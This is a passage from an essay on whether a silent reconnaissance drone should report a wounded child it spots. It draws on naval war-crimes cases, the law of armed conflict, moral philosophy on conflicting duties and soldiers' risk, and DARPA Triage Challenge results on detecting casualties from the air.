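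The tribunal did not count this breach when it sentenced Dönitz, partly because of evidence from the American admiral Chester Nimitz. *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"* recounts Nimitz's statement that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors either, if doing so meant "undue additional hazard" or would prevent the submarine from continuing its mission. Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, concludes there that the breach became unpunishable and that impractical rules undermine the law. As guidance for commanders, that seems to take the judgment a little too far, because the tribunal still held that Dönitz had broken the law, even though it declined to punish him for something his accusers had also done.

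In October 1946, a British court in Hamburg tried Karl-Heinz Moehle, an officer who had read the order to at least 300 submarine commanders. When they asked what it meant, he told them about a commander who was severely reprimanded for leaving five British airmen on a raft instead of destroying it. The court sentenced Moehle to five years in prison. The trial report reconciles the conviction with the Nuremberg judgment by pointing out that Dönitz had benefited from the order's ambiguity, which Moehle's examples removed. According to the report, an order not to rescue survivors because rescue would endanger the submarine is lawful, but an order to kill them is not.

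Moehle's defence argued that nobody had proved any crew acted on his briefings. The court still convicted him. According to the trial report, the conviction implies that a superior who issues an unlawful order commits a war crime even if no subordinate carries it out.

Moehle's case is a warning for anyone who turns a commander's order into software, because they also decide what a vague order means in practice. If they implement "stay silent" as "delete any footage that does not show the enemy", they turn a lawful order into an order to abandon the wounded.

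Bennett finds that the order's practical effect in late 1942 was "simply nil", because submarine crews kept to the custom of helping fellow seamen. In October, for example, the crew of U-125 gave eight gallons of water to a lifeboat. Bennett also describes an exception in 1944, when the crew of U-852 spent five hours firing at the rafts and wreckage of the Greek steamer Peleus. A drone has no such custom, so it would carry out a badly worded order every time.

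The comparison with the scout is imperfect because the submarines had put their victims in the water. The tribunal could tell a commander not to attack if rescue would be impossible. Telling the patrol not to scout would make less sense, since the flight did not injure the child.

### When the duty leaves room for silence

Submarines are a better comparison for questions 2 and 3 because they too depend on hiding and can reveal their position by transmitting. On 4 March 2026, the US submarine Charlotte sank the Iranian frigate Dena about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. Sri Lankan rescuers, with Indian help, saved 32 people.

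Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* (2026) concludes that the Americans did not breach the duty to search for survivors, even if the submarine never called for help. The frigate had sent its own distress call, rescuers arrived within the hour, and the Americans almost certainly knew about the rescue. The legal experts in The Nightly's *US submarine torpedo attack on warship 'didn't violate international law'*, an Associated Press report, thought it was not yet clear whether the submarine had done enough.

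If Just Security is right, a party does not have to report casualties to people who already know about them. In the example, the test would end at question 2 if the drone's camera showed medics treating the child. Neighbours around the child would not end the test, because they may have no way to reach a doctor.

For question 3, the most useful text is section 8.7 of the U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), quoted by Just Security. It requires submarines to search for and collect survivors as far as military exigencies permit. If doing so would create undue additional hazard or prevent the submarine from accomplishing its mission, the crew should pass on the survivors' location "at the first opportunity" to someone who can help.

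The two excuses are almost word for word those that Nimitz gave at Nuremberg, but the handbook adds the duty to report. Under the handbook, the needs of the mission can excuse a crew from rescuing anyone but can at most delay the report. By analogy, the value of the reconnaissance could more easily justify refusing action C, in which the drone stays overhead, than withholding the message in action B.

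The ICRC's 2017 commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, in the passages that Just Security quotes, says that a submarine may alert others as long as this does not make it detectable to the enemy. A report that is impossible seconds after an attack may become feasible once the submarine has left the area. What counts as "possible" also changes if technology allows the submarine to transmit without revealing its precise location.

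The scout's silence is therefore excusable for as long as a transmission would put the patrol in serious danger. That may be the full 40 minutes, or less if the patrol gets away sooner. A submarine's captain is on board and can judge when the danger has passed, but the drone has to get that information from its orders or from a message.

### The three actions under the test

Action A, finishing the flight in silence, complies with every order. If the danger to the patrol justifies the delay and the base informs the medics when the drone lands, it also complies with the duty. The orders and the duty then do not conflict in law, even though the child waits 65 minutes.

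Action B breaks the silence order. If the danger is serious, the law does not require B. But if the patrol has already left and the enemy has no receivers nearby, the qualifying words no longer excuse the silence, and the duty requires a prompt report.

Action C breaks the orders on silence, route and task, and the law will seldom require it. Once the medics have received a single message giving the child's location, staying overhead helps only if they could not otherwise find the child. If they could, the orders conflict only with a wish to do more than the law requires.

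Under question 4, the designer looks for an action that is not on the list. Sparrow and colleagues mention that navies already have devices that a submarine can leave behind to send a short burst after it has gone. The scout in the example carries no such device, but suppose it could drop one with a ten-minute delay. The medics would then reach the child after 35 minutes, and the enemy would locate the device instead of the drone. This might satisfy both the duty and the purpose of the silence order. However, it might also lead the enemy to the child, and any signal would reveal that somebody is in the area.

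The outcome therefore depends on facts that the example leaves open:

| Assumed facts | Question that ends the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order forbids reporting the wounded at any time | 1 | Nobody may give or load the order |
| Medics are already treating the child | 2 | A breaches no duty |
| A transmission would seriously endanger the patrol | 3 | A is lawful if the base informs the medics on landing |
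| The danger is slight, and a delayed device would satisfy both rules | 4 | The drone should use the device |
| The danger is slight, and only an immediate message would help | None | True conflict: the law requires B |

When the danger is serious, the law permits the commander to impose silence but doesn't require it. A commander who thinks the child's chances justify the risk to the patrol may lawfully allow B.

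### Why the usual ways of ranking rules fall short

Lawyers have three traditional tools for choosing between conflicting rules. A higher rule prevails over a lower one, a specific rule over a general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set up a study group on the overlaps that arise as international law expands, and Koskenniemi (2006) brought the group's work together in *Fragmentation of international law*. The study is about conflicts within international law, so applying the tools to a commander's order requires some care.

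In a true conflict, the duty under IHL defeats the order because it is the higher rule. But this ranking helps only after somebody has established that the duty requires a report now. Where the duty extends only as far as military considerations allow, those considerations, including the soldiers' safety, are already part of the higher rule. Everyone can then agree that the treaty outranks the order and still disagree about what those considerations allow.

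The principle that a specific rule overrides a general one applies only between rules of comparable authority. Otherwise, any commander could override the Geneva Conventions by writing a sufficiently detailed order. The principle therefore does not justify radio silence, even though the order governs one drone on one flight and the treaty governs all wars. It is also unclear which rule is more specific here, because the order is more precise about the time and the radio, while the duty is more precise about the person in need.

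An order given this morning does not override a treaty of 1949 just because it is later. A later rule replaces an earlier one when the same lawmaker has changed its mind, and a commander has no power to repeal a treaty.

Specificity and date are more useful for resolving conflicts between a commander's own orders. Suppose a standing order requires drones to report wounded civilians, and today's order imposes radio silence. Today's order is later and more specific, so it would normally prevail, but the commander may have forgotten the standing order when writing it. A drone already flying under radio silence cannot ask, as an operator could, so the commander should state before take-off whether the silence covers casualty reports.

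### Current guidance for drone crews

Ukrainian forces have a 2025 booklet from Geneva Call with guidance close to the example. *Guidelines & Key Issues in compliance with international humanitarian law* covers reconnaissance as well as attacks, and two of its four authors are lawyers from the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. It recommends that crews, when feasible, use reconnaissance drones for humanitarian purposes, such as supporting an evacuation, and "report situations requiring civilian assistance", which plainly include a bleeding child.

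The booklet does not define "when feasible", and it has no rule on radio silence. A crew in the example would know that it should normally report the child, but would have to decide for itself whether the danger to the patrol justified waiting. The advice is also easy to miss, because the launch checklist at the back covers targets, civilians near a strike and possible civilian losses afterwards, but not wounded people whom the drone happens to find.

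Geneva Call recommends that an autonomous system that loses contact should switch automatically to a safe mode, such as returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself. A drone that shuts down or destroys itself in the field may take with it the only record of the child, which it would have brought back by returning to base. Designers also need to make sure that the software does not mistake deliberate radio silence for a lost connection.

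Geneva Call also requires drones used for humanitarian work to be clearly identifiable and to serve no military purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to use reconnaissance drones for such work. The most likely reading is that the requirement does not cover a reconnaissance drone that only reports a casualty it happens to find.

The booklet holds commanders responsible for issuing unlawful orders and for failing to act on violations they knew or should have known about. A commander could close much of the gap by adding two items to the planning checklist: what the drone should do if it finds a wounded person, and when or where its silence ends.

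## Which duty should win when the law leaves a choice

If a transmission would seriously endanger the patrol, the law lets the commander either keep the drone silent or have it report the child. Choosing between them is then a moral question. Philosophers have written both about how to act when two duties conflict and about how much danger soldiers should accept for the sake of civilians.

### Duties that can be outweighed

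In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross thinks he should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so would let him help the victims of an accident. He rejects Immanuel Kant's view that a duty such as keeping promises never gives way to the duty to relieve distress, which would leave the victims without help. He also rejects G. E. Moore's view that the right act is the one that produces the most good, which in his view makes promises too easy to break. If keeping a promise would give one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would give somebody else 1,001, Ross doubts that anyone would feel bound to break it.

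His own answer is that there are several kinds of duty, which he calls prima facie duties. A person should fulfil each one unless a weightier duty opposes it. They include duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, help people and avoid injuring them. Three of these bear on the drone's message, which would help the child, break a promise to the patrol and perhaps get soldiers killed. If the army's own fire had wounded the child, the duty to make up for a wrong might also apply.

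Ross gives no formula for weighing duties. He says a person has to study the situation and reach a "considered opinion", which may be mistaken. He anticipates the objection that this leaves people without a principle for deciding, and replies that Moore's theory has the same gap, because it cannot show whether a given amount of knowledge is worth more than a given amount of pleasure. That is a fair answer to Moore, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to write an instruction before the flight. Ross is more useful for ruling out fixed instructions. On his view, neither "keep silent" nor "report the wounded" can be right in every situation, because whether an act is right depends on everything that matters about it.

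According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), Ross's moral philosophy seemed to suffer from criticism in the later twentieth century but has since attracted new interest.

### What the losing duty leaves behind

Ross says that when someone rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress, the promise still has some moral weight. The one who broke it feels compunction, though not shame, and has a duty to make it up somehow to the person they made the promise to.

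In his 1965 paper *Ethical Consistency*, Bernard Williams argued that conflicts between duties are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, at least one is false, and a person who finds out which can drop it without regret. Choosing one duty over another does not show that the other was a mistake, so the duty not chosen can still leave regret or a reason to make amends.

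In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a dilemma does not prove that a person's principles are inconsistent. Principles are consistent if people could follow all of them in some possible circumstances, even if bad luck prevents it today. She concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often. An army that sends out a scout with no safe way to report a casualty has failed to do this, even if its commander then makes the best choice available.

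Ross and Marcus disagree about whether the overridden duty was ever fully binding. Ross thinks that only the weightier duty is a duty in the strict sense, whereas Marcus thinks that both are. The disagreement makes little difference to the commander, who on either view owes something to those whose claim was overridden.

If the commander keeps the drone silent, the child still has a claim to help. The law already requires the base to inform the medics once the drone lands, and the base should also tell them how old the sighting is. If the child dies, the family should learn what the drone saw and why the army waited, although the army may have to delay that explanation until it endangers no one. Logicians call these fallback duties contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once someone has failed to carry out another duty.

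The patrol has a similar claim if the drone transmits, because the enemy may then have a bearing on the drone. The base knows this, so it should warn the soldiers if it can do so safely, help them move and later explain the decision to them. The design needs to include these steps as well as the message to the medics.

### The case for the child

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) contains the best-known argument for a duty to rescue. A person walking past a shallow pond sees a drowning child and can save the child by wading in, though their clothes will get muddy. Almost everyone agrees that the person must wade in. Singer bases this duty on a general principle: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. He adds that neither the victim's distance nor the presence of other people who could help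 makes a moral difference.

Singer's remark about distance matters for a drone, because its commander may be many kilometres from the child. If Singer is right, seeing the child through a camera creates the same duty as standing at the edge of the pond. With no patrol nearby, sending one message would be an even smaller sacrifice than muddying one's clothes, and failing to send it would be excusable under very few moral theories.

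The principle gives a less definite answer when the patrol is there. The walker bears the loss from the rescue, but here six other people might bear it, and their lives are plainly of comparable importance to the child's. However, the message only puts those lives at risk, and the risk may be large or very small. Singer's argument therefore supports reporting the child when the enemy is unlikely to find the patrol, and it weakens as that danger grows.

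Rescue drones also remove a common excuse for leaving wounded enemy soldiers behind. Armies often do so because retrieving them could get the rescuers killed. Rego (2026), in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, describes this as threshold deontology, in which a duty binds until the harm from obeying it passes a certain point. Rescue drones reduce that harm. An officer who once had to weigh one wounded enemy against the risk to four medics now weighs that person against $35,000 of equipment and "a small operational security risk". Sparrow and colleagues make a similar point about uncrewed ships.

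Rego's comparison settles whether to risk the aircraft. If the army rejected action C, in which the drone stays overhead, only because the enemy might shoot the drone down, it would be putting the price of a machine above a child's chance of survival. But the operational security risk that Rego calls small is, in the example, the risk that the enemy will find six people. Rego also notes that drone operators can be in danger because they have to stay within range.

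### The case for the patrol

The soldiers chose their hiding place, and perhaps how long to stay, on the understanding that the drone would not transmit. For Ross, deliberately leading people to count on you is an implicit promise. He thinks that helping others outweighs a promise only when the good it does is very great and the promise is comparatively trivial. Saving a child's life is a very great good, but a promise on which six lives may depend is not trivial, so Ross's test tends to favour the patrol whenever the danger is serious.

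Abbate (2014) adds an argument from loyalty. She rejects the principle that soldiers must take risks to protect all innocent civilians, because it would require them to violate strict duties of obedience and loyalty and to go beyond their special obligations to comrades. The argument could still apply to a drone's operator and commander, who have comrades even though the drone does not.

The patrol's case also draws on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Ross considers the duty not to injure people more binding than the duty to help them, and observes that we would not generally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive. If the drone transmits, the army creates a new danger to the patrol, whereas silence may allow the child to die of a wound that somebody else inflicted.

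It makes little difference that the enemy, not the drone, would do the killing. Someone who tells a gunman where his target is hiding has done worse than a passer-by who fails to call an ambulance, though neither fires a shot. Unlike some informers, the army would not want the patrol to die, but it would knowingly give the enemy a clue.

The distinction is weaker here for a different reason. The same army sent both the drone and the soldiers. If an aid organisation's drone had filmed the child and sent a signal that exposed the patrol, the organisation would have endangered people over whom it had no authority. An army, by contrast, sends its own soldiers into danger all the time. A commander who orders stretcher-bearers across open ground exposes them to enemy fire, but if the order is justified, hardly anyone would say that the commander has injured them. The duty to the wounded also belongs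 to the party to the conflict, which includes the soldiers, so asking them to bear some of the burden is different from imposing it on strangers.

But stretcher-bearers know their orders and can take cover, while the patrol would not know that its situation had changed. The patrol's remaining case therefore rests mostly on the promise and the size of the danger, rather than on a general rule against doing harm.

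The commander can change the promise before take-off by telling the soldiers that the drone will stay silent unless it finds a badly wounded person and the danger to the soldiers is below an agreed level. A message on those terms would not betray anyone's trust. The soldiers would be in as much danger as before, but they could choose a hiding place with a second way out.

### How much risk soldiers should accept for civilians

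The main modern dispute is about attacks. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots bombed from high altitude to stay out of range of anti-aircraft fire. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, says that this made their bombing less accurate and killed more civilians than flying lower would have. NATO in effect moved some of the danger from its pilots to people on the ground.

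Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, defended a version of this priority in 2005. According to Luban's summary in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), they held that an army should put the lives of its own civilians, and of others under its state's effective control, above those of its soldiers, but put its soldiers above enemy civilians outside that control. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript, so the state needs a compelling reason to endanger him.

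Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in May 2009, after a war in Gaza, that armies should take the same care around the other side's noncombatants as around their own. Rocker (2009) quotes this guideline in *Bombing civilians*, and Luban recounts the imaginary cases behind it. The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah has captured a kibbutz, and Israeli soldiers must retake it. The civilians inside are first Israelis, then Americans who support Israel, then Americans who protest against it, and finally Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. The cases differ only in the civilians' nationality or opinions. If the soldiers should accept some danger to spare the Israelis, it is hard to say in which case they may stop accepting it.

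Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that a kibbutz in Israel is under Israeli control, so the cases prove nothing about Gaza. They agreed that an army must accept burdens to reduce harm to civilians, but denied that these must include endangering its soldiers. They cited leaflets and more than 150,000 warning phone calls as evidence of such efforts. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army that has to fight its way into a place does not control it, and that phone calls are not enough, because the old, the sick and those caring for them often stay behind.

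McMahan shares Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but thinks that both sides argue badly. He answers Kasher and Yadlin with the example of a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. He argues that her duty to protect her son cannot give him permission to harm them, and that a state's duty to its soldiers likewise cannot allow them to do anything to civilians that would otherwise be wrong. He disagrees with Margalit and Walzer that soldiers are fair targets merely because they can injure others. He also doubts that reducing overall violence is the right aim, since surrendering to an aggressor would often achieve it.

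The two sides returned to the subject seven years later. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) ask how a state can justify to a soldier the danger it exposes him to. Walzer had proposed that soldiers accept "some risk" to spare civilians, as long as this does not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin object that this phrase is too vague for any army to use, since every commander would interpret it differently. They add that trying to separate fighters from their neighbours can deprive soldiers of surprise and reveal their positions. In their view, the real choice is between justified and excessive risk.

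Walzer (2016) responds that by "justified" they mean whatever the mission requires, so they would have soldiers take no additional risk to protect civilians. He also finds that they waver, because they accept that an attack must not cause disproportionate harm to civilians. He points out that this rule will often exclude the way of attacking that is safer for soldiers and require them to use a more dangerous one.

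McMahan's errand shows why a state's special duty to its soldiers does not entitle them to shift harm onto civilians. But Kasher and Yadlin are right that soldiers deserve a clear answer about the risks they must run, and an instruction to accept "some risk" would be even less use to a drone than to a platoon.

How much risk soldiers should have to accept remains an open question. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes the traditional view as requiring soldiers to accept extra risk until any more would make the mission fail. It criticises this view for treating soldiers' lives as a matter of military necessity instead of valuing them for their own sake. A letter in The New York Review of Books argued that conscripts, unlike professionals, have not accepted the danger of death as part of their job. If so, it might matter whether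 the six soldiers are conscripts or professionals.

### When the danger comes from a wound

Margalit and Walzer accepted the political scientist Shlomo Avineri's objection that no army can look after enemy civilians as it does its own. A state must protect its own civilians against any attack, they wrote, but foreign civilians "only when it is itself attacking". In the earlier exchange, they had given the example of Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, in which Israel could endanger its soldiers for its own citizens without committing itself to do the same for the citizens of other states.

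The patrol is not attacking the child. If the child is a foreigner outside the army's control and somebody else inflicted the wound, neither side in the dispute has shown that the soldiers must accept danger to save the child. Citing Margalit and Walzer in support of breaking radio silence would therefore be a mistake, at least without a further argument.

In McMahan's errand example, a mother's instructions cannot permit her son to run over a bystander. But they might be a good reason for him not to stop for an injured stranger on a dangerous road. A reason that cannot justify inflicting harm may still justify declining to help, so the example does not settle whether a duty to help outweighs orders.

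The child's claim therefore rests on the general duty to rescue and on the particular protection the law gives the wounded. The duty to rescue usually requires less sacrifice than the duty not to kill. The walker at the pond must save the drowning child even if it ruins his shoes, but few people think he must accept a serious risk of drowning.

The child would have a stronger claim in two situations. If the army's own shell caused the wound, the army owes the child more than a stranger would. If the army controls the area, or the child is one of its own citizens, Kasher and Yadlin would also expect soldiers to accept danger. A drone can seldom tell who fired a shell or whether a child is a citizen. But the commander often knows who controls the ground and whether the army has been shelling it, and can write the order accordingly.

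What people treat as normal also matters. Luban notes that, depending on this baseline, one can describe the same choice as soldiers pushing danger onto civilians or as soldiers bravely accepting danger on their behalf. The same applies to the drone's silence. If scouts normally report casualties, silence withholds help that the child could expect, but if they normally stay silent, reporting looks like generosity at the soldiers' expense. The rules discussed earlier favour describing silence as withholding help, because they require care for the wounded and allow delay only with an excuse.

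When the danger to the patrol is slight, the commander should put the child first and order or allow action B, the single short message. When the message would probably lead the enemy to six people who were counting on silence, the commander should put the patrol first and make sure the medics leave the moment the drone lands. In cases between these, a commander who warned the soldiers about the exception can accept more risk to them for the child's sake than one who promised complete silence.

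Luban prefers to let the officers who write the rules of engagement, rather than the patrol, decide where these lines fall, partly because the officers have time to think and partly because their own lives are not at stake. This reasoning applies well to the drone, since its instructions have to be written before take-off.

### Wounded children as bait

If the enemy learns that a drone will break radio silence for a wounded child, it can place a child where the drone will pass, set up its receivers and wait. It could do this without injuring anyone, by leaving an already wounded child untreated or telling a healthy one to lie still under a stained blanket. The law forbids such tricks, but an enemy may use them anyway. Besides endangering soldiers, a policy meant to protect children might give the enemy a reason to hurt them.

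Kasher and Yadlin raised a related worry in The New York Review of Books in 2009, writing that Margalit and Walzer's guideline would encourage terrorism. Margalit and Walzer answered that civilians are useful as cover only because soldiers are not allowed to kill them at will, and nobody proposes removing that protection to solve the problem. Armies have to plan for the risk instead. They already do so on the ground, where an enemy may keep a wounded soldier in his sights and wait for rescuers. Troops usually respond by using smoke or covering fire, or by waiting until dark, rather than refusing as a rule to collect the wounded.

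Keeping the drone's instructions secret could discourage the use of bait for a while, since the enemy is unlikely to stage a casualty without some confidence that the drone will respond. But the secret would be hard to keep. The enemy might capture a drone and study its software, or notice that medics keep arriving soon after a drone has passed. The patrol must also know the policy to give meaningful consent, and captured soldiers might reveal it.

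Another way to discourage baiting is to make the drone's response less predictable. Baiting is worthwhile for the enemy only if p × G is greater than c, where p is the probability that the drone transmits immediately when it sees a wounded child, G is the value of that transmission to the enemy, and c is the value of what the enemy gives up to set the trap. If, for illustration, G is ten times c, the drone would have to transmit immediately in fewer than one case in ten to remove the incentive. More than nine in ten children who really were wounded would then get no immediate report, and the commander would have to explain to a family that chance had decided whether their child was reported immediately.

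A better option is to make the transmission less useful to the enemy. The drone could fly on and transmit from a point on its route where a bearing would reveal little about the patrol, after a delay that varies between flights. With a delay of 5 to 15 minutes, the medics would reach the child in 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 25 under B and 65 under A. The enemy would still learn that a drone was in the area, so this works only if the route leads far enough away from the patrol.

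The third reply is to judge the policy as a whole rather than the single flight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war describes philosophers who assess the rules of war by their long-run results, or by what states and citizens have agreed to or would agree to. Others ask directly what reasons bear on a particular act of killing. The bait objection belongs with the first approach, since reporting one child does little harm unless the enemy learns to expect such reports. But anyone who counts the traps a policy might encourage must also count the children it would save. If drones always stayed silent, the enemy would have no reason to stage casualties, but every real casualty would have to wait for the drone to land.

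McMahan argues that a firm rule is sometimes better than case-by-case judgement because people judge badly when they are morally uncertain and have an interest in the answer. He therefore wants the law to ban all intentional attacks on civilians, even though he believes some could be morally justified. A commander could likewise require the drone to delay every report made near a hidden patrol, knowing that some immediate reports would do no harm. If a child dies during an unnecessary delay, the rule has still harmed that child, and the army owes the family the same honest account it owes any other.

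The bait objection is therefore strong against a drone that always transmits at once from directly above the child, and much weaker against one that waits and moves away first. If the army finds that the enemy is staging casualties in an area, the commander can lengthen the delay there or temporarily suspend early reports. A mere suspicion that this might happen somewhere does not justify withholding early reports everywhere.

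## Confirming the casualty and listing what the drone can do

An order that lets the scout report a badly wounded person is useful only if the drone can recognise one. Its software has to infer from a grid of pixels whether something on the ground is a person, and whether that person is alive and hurt. If the drone misses the child, no medics set out. If it mistakes a sack of grain for a child and breaks radio silence, it may expose six soldiers for nothing.

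### How a drone recognises a wounded person

Recognition usually happens in stages. One program, trained on labelled pictures, marks the parts of each video frame that probably contain a person and gives each a score. In daylight it can work from a colour camera. At night, or when clothing blends into the ground, a thermal camera helps because a living body is usually warmer than the surface beneath it. Another program then searches the marked areas for blood, a missing limb, an odd posture or a lack of movement.

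Wounded people rarely carry a protective emblem such as the red cross. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) therefore suggests that military drones treat a person's visible condition as a protective sign. This would shift some of the responsibility for recognition from the wounded person to the drone's operator.

Vital signs are the hardest to measure from the air. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) describes how robot dogs from the University of Maryland measure them at close range. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so a camera on the robot's arm films the forehead and cheeks. Software converts these colour changes into frequencies and estimates the pulse from them. A 3D camera measures breathing from chest movement.

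Some rough arithmetic shows why this is difficult for a scout. Suppose it flies 100 metres up and looks straight down with a camera that has a 60-degree field of view and takes pictures 3,840 pixels wide. Each picture covers about 115 metres of ground, or three centimetres per pixel. A child 1.1 metres tall is about 37 pixels long, which may be enough to recognise a human shape, but the face is only about four pixels across. A lens with ten times the magnification would make the face 40 pixels wide, but the picture would cover less than 12 metres of ground, and every shake of the aircraft would move the face around the picture.

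The software also needs roughly ten seconds of steady footage to tell a pulse of 90 beats a minute from one of 96. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time, so the scout would have to slow down, circle or keep turning its camera back towards the child.

Teams that build rescue robots therefore divide the work. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge*, aircraft find the casualties and film them from above, while ground vehicles measure vital signs and locate injuries. Derek Paley, who leads the Maryland team, likewise says in WTOP News' *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025) that ground robots make assessments that drones cannot. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) points out that ground robots have trouble with debris and need time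 to reach each person, and concludes that neither kind of robot is sufficient alone.

The scout has no partner on the ground, so it can realistically report only that a person is lying still at a certain position and appears to be bleeding. That is still useful to medics, who will examine the child themselves.

### Results from the DARPA Triage Challenge

The most useful public tests come from the Triage Challenge, a contest run by the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) between 2023 and 2026. Drones and robots searched for mock casualties and assessed their injuries. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. DARPA (2026) wants drones and ground robots to handle only the first stage, picking out the people medics should examine urgently.

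DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* lists the conditions at the 2025 event as darkness, rough terrain, moving obstacles and degraded sensing, which would also make scouting difficult. Each team made two runs, called C130 Attack and Night Ambush. DARPA scored each run by adding points for correct findings about injuries and subtracting penalties for wrong ones. DART, a drone team from the research organisation Battelle, won with 728 points. Maryland's team, RoboScout, came second with 630.

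DART scored 536 points in one run and 192 in the other, whereas another team, UAS-DTU, scored 109 and 278 respectively. The scene that suited one system was evidently harder for the other, so a buyer cannot assume that a score from one place will hold in the next. The scores also do not show how often an alarm was right, because a team could reach the same total with many correct findings and many penalties or with few of both.

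The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. According to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, teams of robots worked with two medics in two 25-minute scenarios, a daytime tornado at an open-air market and a night attack on a military base. RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics searching without robots for comparison found about half. Infobae reports that the tornado scenario had 54 casualties in buildings, cellars and cars.

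RoboScout won the main prize of $1.5 million and the award for vital signs. According to Infobae, DART, which had won the two earlier events using only drones, came second. Drones can therefore do much of the work of finding casualties, though a robot that can walk up to the patient is best suited to measuring a pulse.

The improvement from half to all is impressive, but a team of drones, robot dogs and medics achieved it in a place where everybody knew there were casualties. RoboScout's crew also steered its robots by hand for almost 40% of each run. The scout would have nobody to steer it, and most of the ground it flew over would be empty. Jeremy Pamplin, who managed the programme for DARPA, says the teams still need to test their models on data from real trauma patients, because they trained the models mainly in simulations.

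Published figures can also leave out failed runs. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system that operated autonomously in three scenarios, but evaluates only the two in which the robots ran stably. Leaving out the third is reasonable for studying the software, but an army that wants to know how many wounded people a drone will find should count it too, because casualties get no help when the system fails.

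### What remains hard to see

Young children are probably harder to detect than adults because they cover fewer pixels and have different proportions. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, the engineer Joshua Gaus says that robots miss things that were not in their training data. RoboScout's team trained its ground robots on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images of injured people. A set that size could easily include few young children, so a designer should check how many it contains before relying on a detector to find them.

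Age can be hard to estimate from above, because a teenager and a short adult can look the same without an object of known size nearby. Both have the same legal claim to care if wounded, so the mistake matters mainly to the medics, who may need smaller equipment and different doses for a child. The drone can report the person's estimated length and leave the medics to judge age and treatment.

Clothing hides many wounds. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in* (Tucker, 2026) describes a training exercise in Virginia in which drones and robot dogs surveyed a mock road accident for ten minutes before the medics entered. One medic ran to a talking manikin whose arm ended above the wrist. As he cut away its clothes and prepared a tourniquet, blood burst from its upper thigh, revealing a second injury that could have killed the patient.

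Internal bleeding is even harder to detect. In the final, RoboScout identified three casualties who at first seemed stable but were getting worse because of internal bleeding. But the US Army is still pursuing sensors that touch the patient. Hepburn's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* describes a May 2026 trial in Poland in which combat medics attached sensors to casualties so that evaluators could see how well the devices identified internal bleeding. *ATRACT* (2026) combines a search drone with wearable sensors. Soldiers can put on such sensors before a battle, but a child in a village won't have them. The scout should therefore never report that someone is "lightly wounded" merely because it sees little blood.

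A person who died recently can still look warm to a thermal camera because a body takes hours to cool, while a living person under a wet blanket may look cold. Breathing would show that the person is alive, but chest movement is difficult to see from a moving aircraft. If the drone reports a dead person as living, medics make a dangerous journey for someone they cannot save, and if it reports a living person as dead, they may not go at all. The drone can avoid both errors by reporting "not moving, condition unknown".

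The way engineers build these systems leaves them vulnerable to feigned injuries. The casualties in the DARPA final were about 500 trained volunteers with simulated wounds, and the organisers heated the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground as real blood does. A detector trained on such scenes learns to classify an actor with stage blood as a wounded person, which is what an enemy setting a trap would want. Adding a thermal camera does not solve this if the enemy also warms the blood.

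### What to do about doubt

Under Article 50 of Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The rule exists mainly to stop soldiers from attacking people they cannot identify. For an unarmed scout drone, it also means that staff at the base cannot withhold help from the child on the grounds that the figure in the picture might be a fighter. Even a fighter is protected if he is wounded and has stopped fighting.

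Before reporting a person, the drone therefore needs to estimate whether they are alive and require help, but it does not need to decide who they are. Article 50 does not cover whether someone needs help. Hinck and colleagues warn that a drone must distinguish the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush, whom the law does not protect from attack. From above, a sniper lying still in the grass can look much like a casualty. The report should mention any visible weapon and the software's confidence in its assessment, so that the medics know what they might be approaching.

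Hinck and colleagues also consider reducing this doubt by putting a radio tag on every portable weapon. An attacking system would treat people without a tag as protected. The researchers acknowledge that every manufacturer and country would have to take part, and that all existing weapons would need tags. The tags would not identify casualties, because a wounded soldier may be lying beside a rifle.

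### What one alarm is worth

A detector can detect most of the wounded people it sees even though about half of its alarms are false. This would happen if, for example, 1 in 50 motionless shapes on the ground were a wounded person, and the detector raised an alarm for 90% of wounded people and 2% of the other shapes.

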